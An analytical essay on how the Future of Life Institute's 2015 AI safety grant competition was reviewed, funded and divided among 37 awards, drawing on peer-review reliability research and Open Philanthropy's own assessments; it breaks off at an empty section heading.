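The number of reviews per proposal matters because experts often disagree about the same proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?*, the largest recent study of this problem. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from who reviewed them and from chance. The measure ranges from 0, where scores are unrelated to the application, to 1, where all reviewers give the same application the same score.

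For a single review, the value ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 at three of the funders. Earlier studies had found 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and between 0.17 and 0.37 at the National Science Foundation. Averaging several reviews helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.25, three reviews have a combined reliability of 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", takes nine reviews. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the three funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviewers per application. Reviewing each of FLI's 300 initial proposals nine times would have taken 2,700 reviews, or about 169 for each of 16 people.

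Suppose that the scores have a reliability of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, and that the best 75 of the 300 proposals are the ones a very large crowd of similar reviewers would rank highest. If FLI had invited the 75 top-scoring proposals after three readings each, it would have invited about 45 of the best 75 and turned away the other 30. The remaining 30 invitations would have gone to weaker proposals, about 20 of them from the next-best quarter. Choosing at random would have found only about 19 of the best 75, so the screening would still have been far better than chance.

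These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published FLI's scores or the number of readings each proposal received. FLI's reviewers may also have disagreed more than the Norwegian ones, because they were judging a new subject on eight factors without weights. Hesselberg and colleagues found that only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, such as a tendency to score far from other reviewers. Much more was specific to the application. They recommend clearer criteria as one of the few remedies, though they expect only small gains.

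Reviewers are better at recognizing weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports how often two reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding, which meant a score better than 2.0 on a scale where 1.0 is best. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise made no difference. The scale explains part of this gap. Fundable scores cover a much narrower range than the others, so a small difference of opinion can move a strong application across the 2.0 cutoff. A funder that can support only 12% of its applicants has the same difficulty, because most of its hard decisions are about proposals that everyone considers good.

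Having reviewers discuss proposals as a panel may not help either. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies in which discussion brought panel members' scores closer together without making the final score more reliable. A different panel might agree on a different list. However, the same article found that in the European Union's Marie Curie grants, groups of about three experts agreed closely even before discussion. Low agreement is therefore common but not inevitable, and FLI's own reviewers could have agreed closely or very little.

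### Dario Amodei's eleven proposals

FLI kept its reviewers anonymous, but Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, had joined the review panel. Amodei is an AI researcher who now heads Anthropic.

Amodei argued for 11 initial proposals, and ten of them advanced to the second round. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without his support. Four won awards and the panel rejected another four. The other two were either rejected or had already withdrawn, but Open Philanthropy's notes do not show which.

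If FLI invited 75 teams, the 65 that were not among Amodei's ten won 33 awards, a success rate of 51%. Amodei's ten won four, a rate of 40%, or 50% if the two uncertain cases had withdrawn. Proposals that were apparently about to be rejected in March therefore did about as well in June as those that had passed without help. More than one award in ten went to a project that FLI would probably have rejected based on its summary.

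That roughly fits the research on reliability, but it is weak evidence. FLI rescued only ten proposals, and Amodei presumably picked the best of those in danger, so the 225 that FLI did reject were probably worse on average. Amodei also served on the panel and may have helped these proposals a second time. Open Philanthropy took the four awards as a sign that having Amodei there was beneficial. They are equally a sign that the outcome depended on who was reading, since FLI might have rescued a different ten with another adviser.

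Before sending the invitations, FLI asked its reviewers how many of the initial proposals were of high quality, then gave Open Philanthropy their estimate and the proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect.

### Novel and interdisciplinary proposals

Disagreement between reviewers is mostly random, so it hurts some applicants and helps others. A bias against speculative proposals would be worse for a program like FLI's, which wanted to fund the ones that other funders would not support.

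Boudreau and colleagues tested for bias in a real competition at an American medical school, for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which yielded 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Authors and evaluators did not know each other's names. Because assignment was random, any consistent difference in scores between evaluators whose own research was close to a proposal's topic and those whose research was further away had to come from the evaluators, not from the quality of the proposals.

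Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. If only the closest experts had done the scoring, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking of 150. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that specialists notice more flaws. Self-interest, such as a wish to hold back competitors, fitted the data less well.

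Very novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign keywords to each proposal, then measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The estimated score fell by 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal. The most novel fifth accounted for nearly all of this drop, and among the more conventional proposals a little extra novelty raised the score. This result is less secure than the one about expertise. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 scores, and the researchers could not assign novelty at random, so highly novel proposals may have had worse prospects.

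These two effects would have affected scores in opposite directions in FLI's competition. A proposal on proving software correct could go to reviewers who had spent their careers on such proofs and would find the weak steps. Hardly anyone specialized in the control of superintelligence, so a proposal on that subject had to go to reviewers from other fields, who would tend to be more generous about the details but might mark it down for being so unfamiliar. It is not known which effect was larger. FLI did at least ask for originality and announce that it would accept high risks, whereas the medical evaluators had instructions only to rate a proposal's likely impact.

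Proposals that combine several disciplines also tend to be funded less often. Bromham and colleagues studied about 18,500 applications to the Australian Research Council and found that the more a proposal mixed disciplines, the less likely it was to be funded (summarized in *Astro‐ecology?*). *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of its main grants.

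FLI had some protection against this problem because its first-round reviewers came from several disciplines, and the purpose of the program was to mix disciplines. Several awards cross disciplines, such as Vincent Conitzer's at Duke University on building ethics into AI. But showing whether such proposals were at a disadvantage would require comparing the winners with the rejected proposals, which remain confidential.

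### Small budgets and withdrawn proposals

Some good proposals left the competition before the review panel met. The applicants who spoke to Open Philanthropy had several complaints, mostly about how FLI ran the process.

Some said it was unclear what research was eligible. GiveWell thought this was partly unavoidable because the topic was so new. In comments on LessWrong, applicants guessed at what would qualify. Sotala considered proposing a study of what human values are, and another commenter warned that FLI seemed to prefer projects closer to computer code. FLI later gave $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford for a project on inferring human values, though his approach was more technical than the one Sotala had in mind.

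Others did not know whether or when to negotiate with their universities about the 15% cap on overhead. Some worried about the makeup of the review panel, which they could not check because FLI kept the names secret. GiveWell attributed part of the trouble to the tight schedule, and thought the process would have gone more smoothly with more planning and more advice from people who had run competitions in AI. Lempel passed applicants' concerns on to FLI and asked for changes in its communications. As far as Lempel could tell, FLI made most of them.

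The most consequential complaint was about money. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists and urged them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". It explained that its reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It expected a much higher success rate for requests of $250,000 than for $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000.

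FLI gave two reasons why a smaller grant need not be a worse one. First, overhead was low. A university could keep at most $37,500 of a $250,000 grant, leaving $212,500 for research. A federal grant would have to be almost $319,000 to leave the same amount at a university that adds 50% to research costs for overhead. Second, FLI suggested that a team might do better to win a modest award now and apply for follow-up money later than to take "a longer shot for a bigger budget up-front".

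Both points are reasonable, but the advice came late. The call had advertised project grants of up to about $500,000, and teams had planned their research accordingly. Those who followed the advice had to shrink a project that reviewers had already liked, then write up to 15 pages about it, for perhaps a fifth of the money. The warning proved accurate, as only three of the 32 project grants exceeded $250,000 and 11 were for $100,000 or less.

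GiveWell's staff spoke with several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing for this reason. None of them did, but other teams dropped out between the rounds, including some from leading institutions whose proposals GiveWell considered strong. GiveWell never had the chance to ask these teams why they left, but it suspected that budget pressure had contributed and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the awards.

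The low budgets plausibly deterred deep learning researchers. Deep learning was the most fashionable part of AI in 2015, and its leading researchers had other sources of money. For them, a small grant wasn't worth a long application, while for a philosopher or an independent researcher it could pay for a year's work. If so, the low budgets favored people with few alternatives, which suited FLI's wish to fund what others would not. They also left the program with less expertise in deep learning, a loss that looks more serious now that the most capable AI systems depend on it.

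GiveWell still judged the panel strong and was pleased with its decisions. It found that the panel consistently based them on the quality of the proposals, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. This assessment carries some weight because Open Philanthropy had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and its staff had attended the final meeting. But Open Philanthropy was hardly neutral, since it had helped fund the program and had placed an adviser on the panel. FLI's staff also reviewed the text before publication, although the published version still includes the complaints.

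About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about relabeled research. Expert review is poorly suited to catching it, because the work is often sound and the team well qualified.

### Advisers among the winners

Three of the winners sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. FLI's January 2015 press release, which Robohub reprinted, lists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi as members, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* adds Nick Bostrom. Russell and Rossi received the two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000, and Bostrom received the only center grant, $1.5 million. The three grants add up to about $2.1 million, a little under a third of the total listed in the annual report.

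None of this shows that the three influenced the decisions, and no published document names them as reviewers. The board also included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so a seat on it did not necessarily involve running FLI's programs. Some members did work closely with the institute, though. Russell, for instance, helped it launch an open letter on autonomous weapons that summer.

The large awards also have an ordinary explanation, which is that FLI had filled its board with prominent people, who tend to win grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the press release about the winners, identifies Rossi as president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific meetings. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence,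 and Manuela Veloso, a past president, who won $200,000 each.

The other connection is Daniel Dewey, who was highly involved in administering the competition and was the contact for questions about project grants. Dewey was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Bostrom was director. According to GiveWell, five applicants were current or former employees or associates of the institute. The published accounts do not describe what part, if any, Dewey had in handling the applications from Oxford. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk and made several of the judgments in its review of the grant.

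GiveWell reported such ties on its own side. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. Two proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the control problem. Its former director worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Another two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where a third GiveWell analyst was a trustee. The field was so small that a panel without any such ties would have excluded most of the people who knew the subject.

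Funders usually have rules for handling reviewers' conflicts of interest. In the biomedical panels described above, only reviewers without a conflict scored an application. FLI's call and FAQ contain no such rule. The institute may have applied one privately, since it promised a review similar to that of the major American agencies. Nothing in GiveWell's account suggests that anyone judged a proposal in which they had an interest.

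Open Philanthropy has since published its rules on conflicts of interest. Staff who investigate grants must update a list of their relationships at least once a year, and its lawyers decide which of these matter. Depending on how close the tie is, the staff member may have to tell the colleagues who approve the grant, hand the evaluation to an independent reviewer or withdraw altogether. FLI could have published similar rules in 2015 without naming any reviewers, and applicants who worried about the panel could have seen how it was supposed to handle conflicts.

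## What a second funder's $1.2 million changed

Open Philanthropy gave the 2015 competition $1,186,000, adding about a fifth to the $6 million that FLI planned to spend from Musk's pledge. Whether the gift also produced a fifth more research depends on what would have happened without it. FLI applied this test of additionality to its applicants, and it applies equally to FLI's donors.

The Center for Global Development's *What to Do When You Can't Prove DFI Additionality* (2020) distinguishes a narrow definition of additionality from a broad one. The paper is about development finance institutions (DFIs), public bodies that invest in businesses in poorer countries, but the distinction also applies to grants. Under the narrow definition, money is additional only if the project would not have gone ahead without it, while under the broad one it is enough that the funder's involvement improved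 the project. The two definitions can give very different answers. World Bank evaluators estimated that the bank's private-investment arm had been essential to only 27% of its projects between 1996 and 2007, though it may well have improved many of the others. Nobody can prove either kind of additionality for a single project, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the funder.

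Open Philanthropy's money paid for proposals that FLI might otherwise have turned down, and its staff helped choose projects and rework their budgets.

### Why Open Philanthropy stepped in

Open Philanthropy had started looking into AI risk before FLI's Puerto Rico conference. Its staff already knew arguments like those in Bostrom's book and wanted to learn what mainstream computer scientists thought of them. When they heard about the conference, they paused their own inquiry and sent Howie Lempel, later the main contact with FLI during the competition, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who later won one of the awards.

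The open letter convinced Open Philanthropy's staff that a wide range of experts saw real risks worth preparing for. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment", but after Musk's pledge it did not know how crowded the field had become or whether the field still needed its money. It planned to see what FLI funded and "what gaps remain".

Lempel reviewed the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, and Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising ones without funding. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. According to GiveWell, this was partly to help FLI plan the second round and partly a sign of good faith, since Open Philanthropy's staff were by then taking an active part in the process. The staff settled the exact sum at the panel meeting in late June, after looking closely at the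 proposals whose funding depended on it. They judged that $1,186,000 would let FLI fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The formal award came in August, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell.

An early promise from one donor can discourage another. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes two donors who are each willing to fill the same gap in a charity's budget. If either learns that the other intends to pay, that donor does best to support something else, so neither has a reason to be open about their plans. In FLI's case the other donor was Musk, who had pledged $4 million beyond the $6 million for this round. If FLI could have drawn on that reserve, Open Philanthropy's gift would have partly replaced Musk's money.

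According to GiveWell, Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million from the outset, but Open Philanthropy considered whether he might give more late in the process if the applications were unusually good. It decided to give only after concluding that an increase was unlikely. In FLI's July 1 press release, Kumar wrote that the remaining $4 million would go to the areas that emerged as most promising, which is consistent with that judgment. This is weak support, though, because by then FLI already had Open Philanthropy's promise and no longer needed to ask Musk for more.

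Open Philanthropy also cared about the competition as a whole, which was the field's first formal call for proposals and the first to seek out mainstream academics. Its staff worried that talented applicants might lose interest in AI safety if FLI rejected good work for lack of money. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), they also hoped that, because they were potential funders, FLI would let them take a larger part in the process than it otherwise had reason to.

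Their main reservation was that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety, a risk they thought every project in such a new field would carry. They also saw some risk that any work on the subject would draw attention and lead to counterproductive regulation, although on balance they expected grants like this one to make such regulation less likely. They considered it somewhat risky for FLI to run such a program entirely with volunteers, even if it kept costs low.

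### Two million dollars a year

Under the terms of Musk's donation, FLI had to pay out $2 million in each of three years. This was hard to do because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding and generally wanted the same amount every year. Most projects were to start in September 2015, so spending would fall as the shorter ones ended.

As a hypothetical example, suppose every project costs $100,000 a year, and FLI funds fifteen three-year projects and five one-year projects. The first year costs $2 million, the most the condition allows. The second and third years cost $1.5 million each, because only the fifteen three-year projects remain. FLI has then spent $5 million, and could not have used the remaining $1 million for anything starting in 2015.

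If the first year's budget is full, every dollar spent on a one-year project therefore leaves two dollars unspent in later years. A two-year project leaves 50 cents unspent for each dollar it costs. GiveWell concluded that FLI could hardly have allocated its whole budget if it funded any short projects.

One solution is to stretch the one-year projects over three years, paying each its $100,000 in annual installments of about $33,000. The five projects then take up $167,000 of the first year's budget instead of $500,000. That leaves about $333,000 free in each of the three years, enough for ten more projects of the same kind.

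A second donor whose money carries no such condition could also solve the problem. If this donor pays the $500,000 for the five short projects, FLI has $500,000 of Musk's money free each year and can add five long projects.

| Plan (in $ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Musk's money unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 long and 5 short projects | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 long and 15 short projects, with the short ones stretched | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
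| 20 long and 5 short projects, with a second donor paying for the short ones | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 0 |

In the last row, $0.5 million from the second donor raises total spending by $1.5 million, because it also lets FLI spend another $1 million that it could not otherwise have used. If there were enough good three-year proposals to fund, a modest gift to FLI could have raised total spending by considerably more than the amount given.

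Open Philanthropy used both methods. It could fund shorter projects with its own money, and its staff looked for one- and two-year projects that could run longer. Many of the teams they approached agreed to extend their projects. Arranging these extensions was a large part of the budget work that Lempel did on about ten projects, and it took Open Philanthropy time but no grant money.

Stretching a budget does not suit every project. A part-time researcher may be happy with a third of the money each year, but a team that needs one full-time person for a year can't easily employ a third of that person for three years. AI Impacts, a forecasting project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept to one year. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FLI's $49,310 would support another year of work from September 2015. With a smaller grant from Oxford's Future of Humanity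 Institute to cover the summer, it was enough for a part-time researcher and a few extras. Spread over three years, the FLI grant would have provided about $16,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy was later surprised by how cheap many of the three-year projects were. They averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. FLI's pressure on applicants to lower their budgets probably explains much of this, but stretching one-year budgets over three years may also have lowered the annual figures.

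FLI's actual grant spending was uneven, starting at about $2.6 million in 2015. The shares in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and *2017 Annual Report* (2018) imply about $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017. The 2015 figure is above Musk's annual limit, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy's money covering part of the first year's cost. The match is only approximate because the grant years ran from September to August and FLI did not separate its spending by donor. Payments over the three years totaled about $6.0 million, leaving roughly $1.1 million of the announced $7.1 million for 2018 or for awards that FLI reduced or ended.

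### Eight projects below the line

When Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the funding cutoff. It has not named them because it did not want to damage their reputations. Its gift comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average of FLI's 32 project grants. The simplest interpretation is that Open Philanthropy funded eight typical projects.

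But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving the other teams less. The awards in its published list add up to $6.7 million. Cutting each by about 10.5% would have brought all 37 within Musk's $6 million, if the yearly limit had allowed it. Open Philanthropy's gift would then have added no projects and made each one about 12% larger. FLI probably couldn't have cut quite that much, since it had already urged applicants to reduce their budgets and some had little left to trim. The gift likely added between zero and eight projects, and closer to eight if the panel preferred to pay its strongest teams in full.

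In August 2015 GiveWell thought it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded these proposals without the grant. By its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy was less certain, and considered it plausible that some would have received money at the expense of others. It also gave itself most of the credit for the four awards that began with Amodei's support in the first round. Because it is not known how many of those four were among the eight, Open Philanthropy estimated that between eight and twelve awards were due to its involvement.

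GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of FLI's winners, though probably not most, would have found money elsewhere. This did not worry it much in 2015, because it expected the competition to help the field indirectly, such as by drawing in new researchers and making the subject respectable. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had concluded that its own money had probably added relatively little to those benefits, since the competition would have taken place anyway. That weakens the 2015 argument, because if the gift did little for the field as a whole, its value depends much more on whether the particular projects needed it.

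Money can also be new to a project without being new to its field. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025) compares two charities. One wins a $2 million contract over three equally capable rivals, and the other persuades a rich person to give $1 million instead of buying a bigger yacht. The $1 million probably does more good, because the rivals would have used the contract money about as well. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a priority, so it might otherwise have spent its $1.2 million on other AI safety work later. But the field was very small in 2015, and it was not obvious that an equally good use would soon turn up.

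Open Philanthropy read the first-year reports of the eight projects and found that six appeared to have gone fairly well, while two had made less progress than expected. That is respectable for research near the bottom of the list of winners. It also fits the evidence that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals against one another, so a project just below a funding line need not be much worse than one just above it. But the researchers were describing their own work, and much of it had barely begun. Open Philanthropy also did not publish the same judgment for the other 29 projects, so it is unclear whether the eight did any worse.

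### A partner that was also raising money

Open Philanthropy relied on FLI for information about the proposals. FLI had reason to point out their weaknesses because it was helping to choose projects, but it also hoped for Open Philanthropy's money, which gave it reason to present the proposals and the review in a good light. GiveWell considered this tension a normal part of dealing with potential grantees, but thought it had sometimes interfered with clear communication. Open Philanthropy's staff could read all the proposals and reports, but in some cases they felt that FLI had not drawn enough attention to particular problems.

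In March, FLI wanted a rough idea of how much Open Philanthropy might give before deciding how many teams to invite to the second round, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know how many good proposals there were before naming a sum. FLI gave its reviewers' estimate, which proved too high. A donor who trusted that estimate might have promised too much, and FLI might then have invited too many teams.

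This could have happened without FLI exaggerating. The reviewers had read only short summaries, and "high quality" can mean many things. In a later grant write-up, *Future of Life Institute General Support*, Open Philanthropy said the competition had produced an "unexpectedly high number of strong proposals". The two statements are compatible if there were more good proposals than Open Philanthropy had expected in such a new field, but fewer than the poll had suggested.

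The announcement of the winners caused a more serious misunderstanding. FLI published its press release on July 1, within days of the panel meeting, and named Open Philanthropy as a funder some weeks before the formal award. Open Philanthropy had expected more time to review the text, but it accepted the blame because it had not understood FLI's schedule and had never told FLI what it expected. FLI had no public relations professional working on the grants, which probably added to the problem. GiveWell was still pleased with the press coverage overall.

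Open Philanthropy concluded that in future competitions it should agree on the timing of announcements well in advance and ask researchers in the field to check messages to applicants before they went out. Despite its reservations, it gave FLI another $100,000 the following year for general support. Its doubts about that grant concerned FLI's news site and campaign against nuclear weapons, not the research program.

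### Three-year awards paid one year at a time

Most of the projects were to last several years, but FLI issued each multi-year award as a series of one-year grants. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their work, hire people and get their universities to approve those plans. Daniel Dewey, who had helped administer the grants, had the same impression.

In September 2015, a three-year award with only its first year guaranteed was worth less to its recipient than an ordinary three-year grant of the same size. A professor might want to hire a researcher for all three years, for example, but could show the university firm funding for only the first. The university could risk having to pay the rest of the salary itself, or the professor could offer a one-year contract, which a good candidate with other options might well refuse.

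FLI and Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for the one-year grants. In its FAQ for applicants, FLI presented yearly renewal as a way to "maximize impact", because it could move money from disappointing projects to successful ones. Open Philanthropy attributed the one-year grants to the structure of the funding available to FLI. Both explanations may be right. If FLI could use only $2 million of Musk's money each year, it may not have been able to commit the later installments, and an annual review would then have made good use of a restriction it had to accept anyway.

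Whether the flexibility was worth the inconvenience depends on how often FLI used it. In its annual report for 2017, FLI still described the payments as going to "the 37 research teams", which suggests that it dropped few of them, though the phrase can't be exact because the one-year awards had ended in August 2016. If nearly every team got its money, the grantees faced uncertainty while FLI gained little from the flexibility. Open Philanthropy thought multi-year grants would have been better, but considered this a minor point that did not change its view of the program.

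### The cost in staff time

Open Philanthropy's staff spent a great deal of time on a fairly small grant. In early 2015 they had aimed to make at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. They most wanted to hire someone for biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics as well as biological weapons. The FLI grant was less than a quarter of that $5 million minimum, and by September they still had not filled the biosecurity position. In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), they called their progress "suboptimal in hindsight" and thought they could have recommended the same grant after a shorter investigation, leaving more time for the search for a biosecurity hire.

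Some of the time Open Philanthropy spent on the program produced results that money alone would not have, such as the reworked budgets and the changes to FLI's messages to applicants. But these were improvements to a program FLI was already running, and the same hours might have done more in a field where Open Philanthropy had nobody.

In 2017, Lempel, who had done much of the work, believed that the benefits of taking part had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less confident that they had been worth his time.

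## How the money was divided among the 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* lists the lead researcher, host institution and recommended amount for every award. The 32 project grants total $4,756,023, the single center grant is $1,500,000, and the four conference and education grants total $448,807, for an overall total of $6,704,830.

FLI did not sort the awards by field. The table groups them in one reasonable way, based on their titles and summaries.

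| Field | Lead researcher | Host | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| | Francesca Rossi | Padova | Machine ethics in group decisions | $275,000 |
| | Percy Liang | Stanford | Failure detection | $255,160 |
| | Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Reliable probabilistic reasoning | $250,000 |
| | Benja Fallenstein | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence | $250,000 |
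| | Owain Evans | Oxford | Inferring human values | $227,212 |
| | Vincent Conitzer | Duke | Machine ethics | $200,000 |
| | Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Anomaly detection | $200,000 |
| | David Parkes | Harvard | Incentives among many AIs | $200,000 |
| | André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | Verifying AI in physical systems | $200,000 |
| | Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain themselves | $200,000 |
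| | Daniel Weld | Washington | Machine ethics in planning | $200,000 |
| | Michael Wellman | Michigan | AI and financial stability | $200,000 |
| | Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, Switzerland | Self-improving AI | $196,650 |
| | Brian Ziebart | Illinois at Chicago | Cautious prediction | $134,247 |
| | Fuxin Li | Georgia Tech | Errors of deep networks | $121,642 |
| | Alex Aiken | Stanford | Proofs about AI software | $100,813 |
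| | Long Ouyang | Theiss Research | Program synthesis | $99,750 |
| | Benjamin Rubinstein | Melbourne | Security of learning systems | $98,532 |
| | Seth Herd | Colorado | Brain-like motivation | $98,400 |
| | Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Human oversight | $50,000 |
| | Adrian Weller | Cambridge | AI agents that police others | $50,000 |
| | Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | Self-referential proofs | $36,750 |
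| | Bart Selman | Cornell | Limits on scaling up AI | $24,950 |
| | Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | Humanlike concepts | $20,000 |
| Policy and strategy | Nick Bostrom | Oxford | Policy research center | $1,500,000 |
| | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | Priorities in AI safety | $119,670 |
| | Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Paths to superintelligence | $100,000 |
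| | Katja Grace | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Forecasting | $49,310 |
| Law, ethics and economics | Heather Roff | Denver | Autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| | Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | Code of ethics for research | $125,000 |
| | Peter Asaro | The New School | Liability | $116,974 |
| | Michael Webb | Stanford | Taxes in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Education and conferences | Wendell Wallach | Yale | Expert workshops | $180,000 |
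| | Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI students | $111,757 |
| | Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Summer program | $88,050 |
| | Moshe Vardi | Rice | Summit on work | $69,000 |

American hosts received 28 of the awards and 61% of the money. British hosts received six awards and 31% of the money, most of it for Bostrom's center, which Oxford planned to run jointly with Cambridge. The other three awards went to hosts in Italy, Switzerland and Australia. Awards listed under Oxford and Stanford account for 39% of the money.

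### Why the published totals differ

FLI has published several totals for the round, and none of them matches the list exactly.

| Figure | Source of the figure | Difference from the list |
|---|---|---|
| $7,186,000 | Musk's $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 | $481,170 more |
| $7.1 million | FLI's annual reports for 2015 and 2016 | $395,170 more |
| "About $7M" | FLI's announcements of July 1, 2015 | $295,170 more |
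| $6.5 million | FLI's current page on the program | $204,830 less |

The July figure of "about $7M", given in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), is the listed total rounded to the nearest million.

The $7.1 million and $6.7 million figures come from the same annual report, but the first can't be a rounding of the second. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have dropped the last digits of the $7.186 million available, which would make $7.1 million the budget for the round and not the sum of the awards. FLI also described the whole program as $11 million in the headline of its announcement, which fits this reading because Musk's full $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's grant comes to $11.186 million. Raises at the yearly renewals can't explain the gap, since FLI was already using the $7.1 million figure in its report for 2015, before any grant had come up for renewal.

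The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives the lowest figure, $6.5 million. It describes the program as completed and the money as awarded to 37 researchers. The figure could be the total FLI finally paid. The annual reports imply that FLI had paid about $6.0 million by the end of 2017, so another $0.5 million in 2018 would bring the total to $6.5 million, and FLI had warned applicants that it would probably cut or drop some grants. But an addition error is just as possible, because leaving any one of the seven $200,000 awards off the list also gives $6.5 million.

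FLI's annual reports and grant pages do not explain either figure, or why $481,170 of the available money does not appear in the list. The rule that Musk's money had to be paid out evenly over three years may have left some of it unusable, but this is a guess. The itemized list is the best basis for comparing fields and grant sizes because anyone can check it. It shows the amounts FLI recommended in 2015, and some teams may have received less.

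### Shares by field

FLI's call for proposals gave a rough expected split. How closely the awards matched it depends mainly on how the three machine ethics projects of Conitzer, Rossi and Weld, which together received $675,000, are counted.

| Area | Expected share | Actual, with machine ethics under computer science | Actual, with machine ethics under ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% (25 awards) | 50% (22 awards) |
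| Policy and strategy | 20% | 26% (4 awards) | 26% (4 awards) |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% (4 awards) | 17% (7 awards) |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 7% (4 awards) | 7% (4 awards) |

In the first count, law, ethics and economics together received less than half of their expected share, and computer science received most of the difference. In the second count, both areas were within two percentage points of their planned shares.

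The second count is fairer for comparison with the plan, because the Future of Life Institute listed machine ethics under law and ethics in its call. The first count gives a better idea of what kind of work the money paid for. Conitzer, Rossi and Weld are computer scientists who proposed to build moral considerations into software, so a reader who saw 17% for "law, ethics and economics" would overestimate how much of the money went to people in those fields.

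Other awards are just as hard to classify. Parkes planned to use economic theory to design rules for systems of many AIs, and Wellman planned to study how trading algorithms could destabilize financial markets. Counting both as economics lowers computer science's share to 44% and raises the share for law, ethics and economics to 23%. Open Philanthropy counted six projects as policy and strategy, two more than are listed in the table, but did not name them.

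The center is even harder to classify, because it could fund several kinds of research. In its report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute credits Bostrom's grant with a computer science paper on learning systems that don't resist interruption. Some of the 26% for policy therefore paid for technical work.

These choices also affect whether the program kept the promise CSER announced in January that most of the money would go to technical AI research. If machine ethics is excluded, computer science received only $4,418 more than half the money. But the promise covered the whole $10 million and was about technical research, a description that fits the machine ethics projects well enough, so 60% is the better figure for judging whether the promise was kept.

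However the projects are labeled, policy received more than FLI had expected, because the center alone took 22% of the money, and education received much less. The education shortfall is larger if only teaching students counts. Wallach's workshops were for experts, and Vardi's summit was meant to draw policymakers' attention to the future of work. Only Salamon and Steinhardt proposed to teach students, and their two grants come to 3% of the total, a fifth of what FLI had expected to spend on education. FLI never published a breakdown of the applications by field, so the shortfall could mean that few people applied to run courses or that the reviewers thought those applications were weak.

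### How large the grants were

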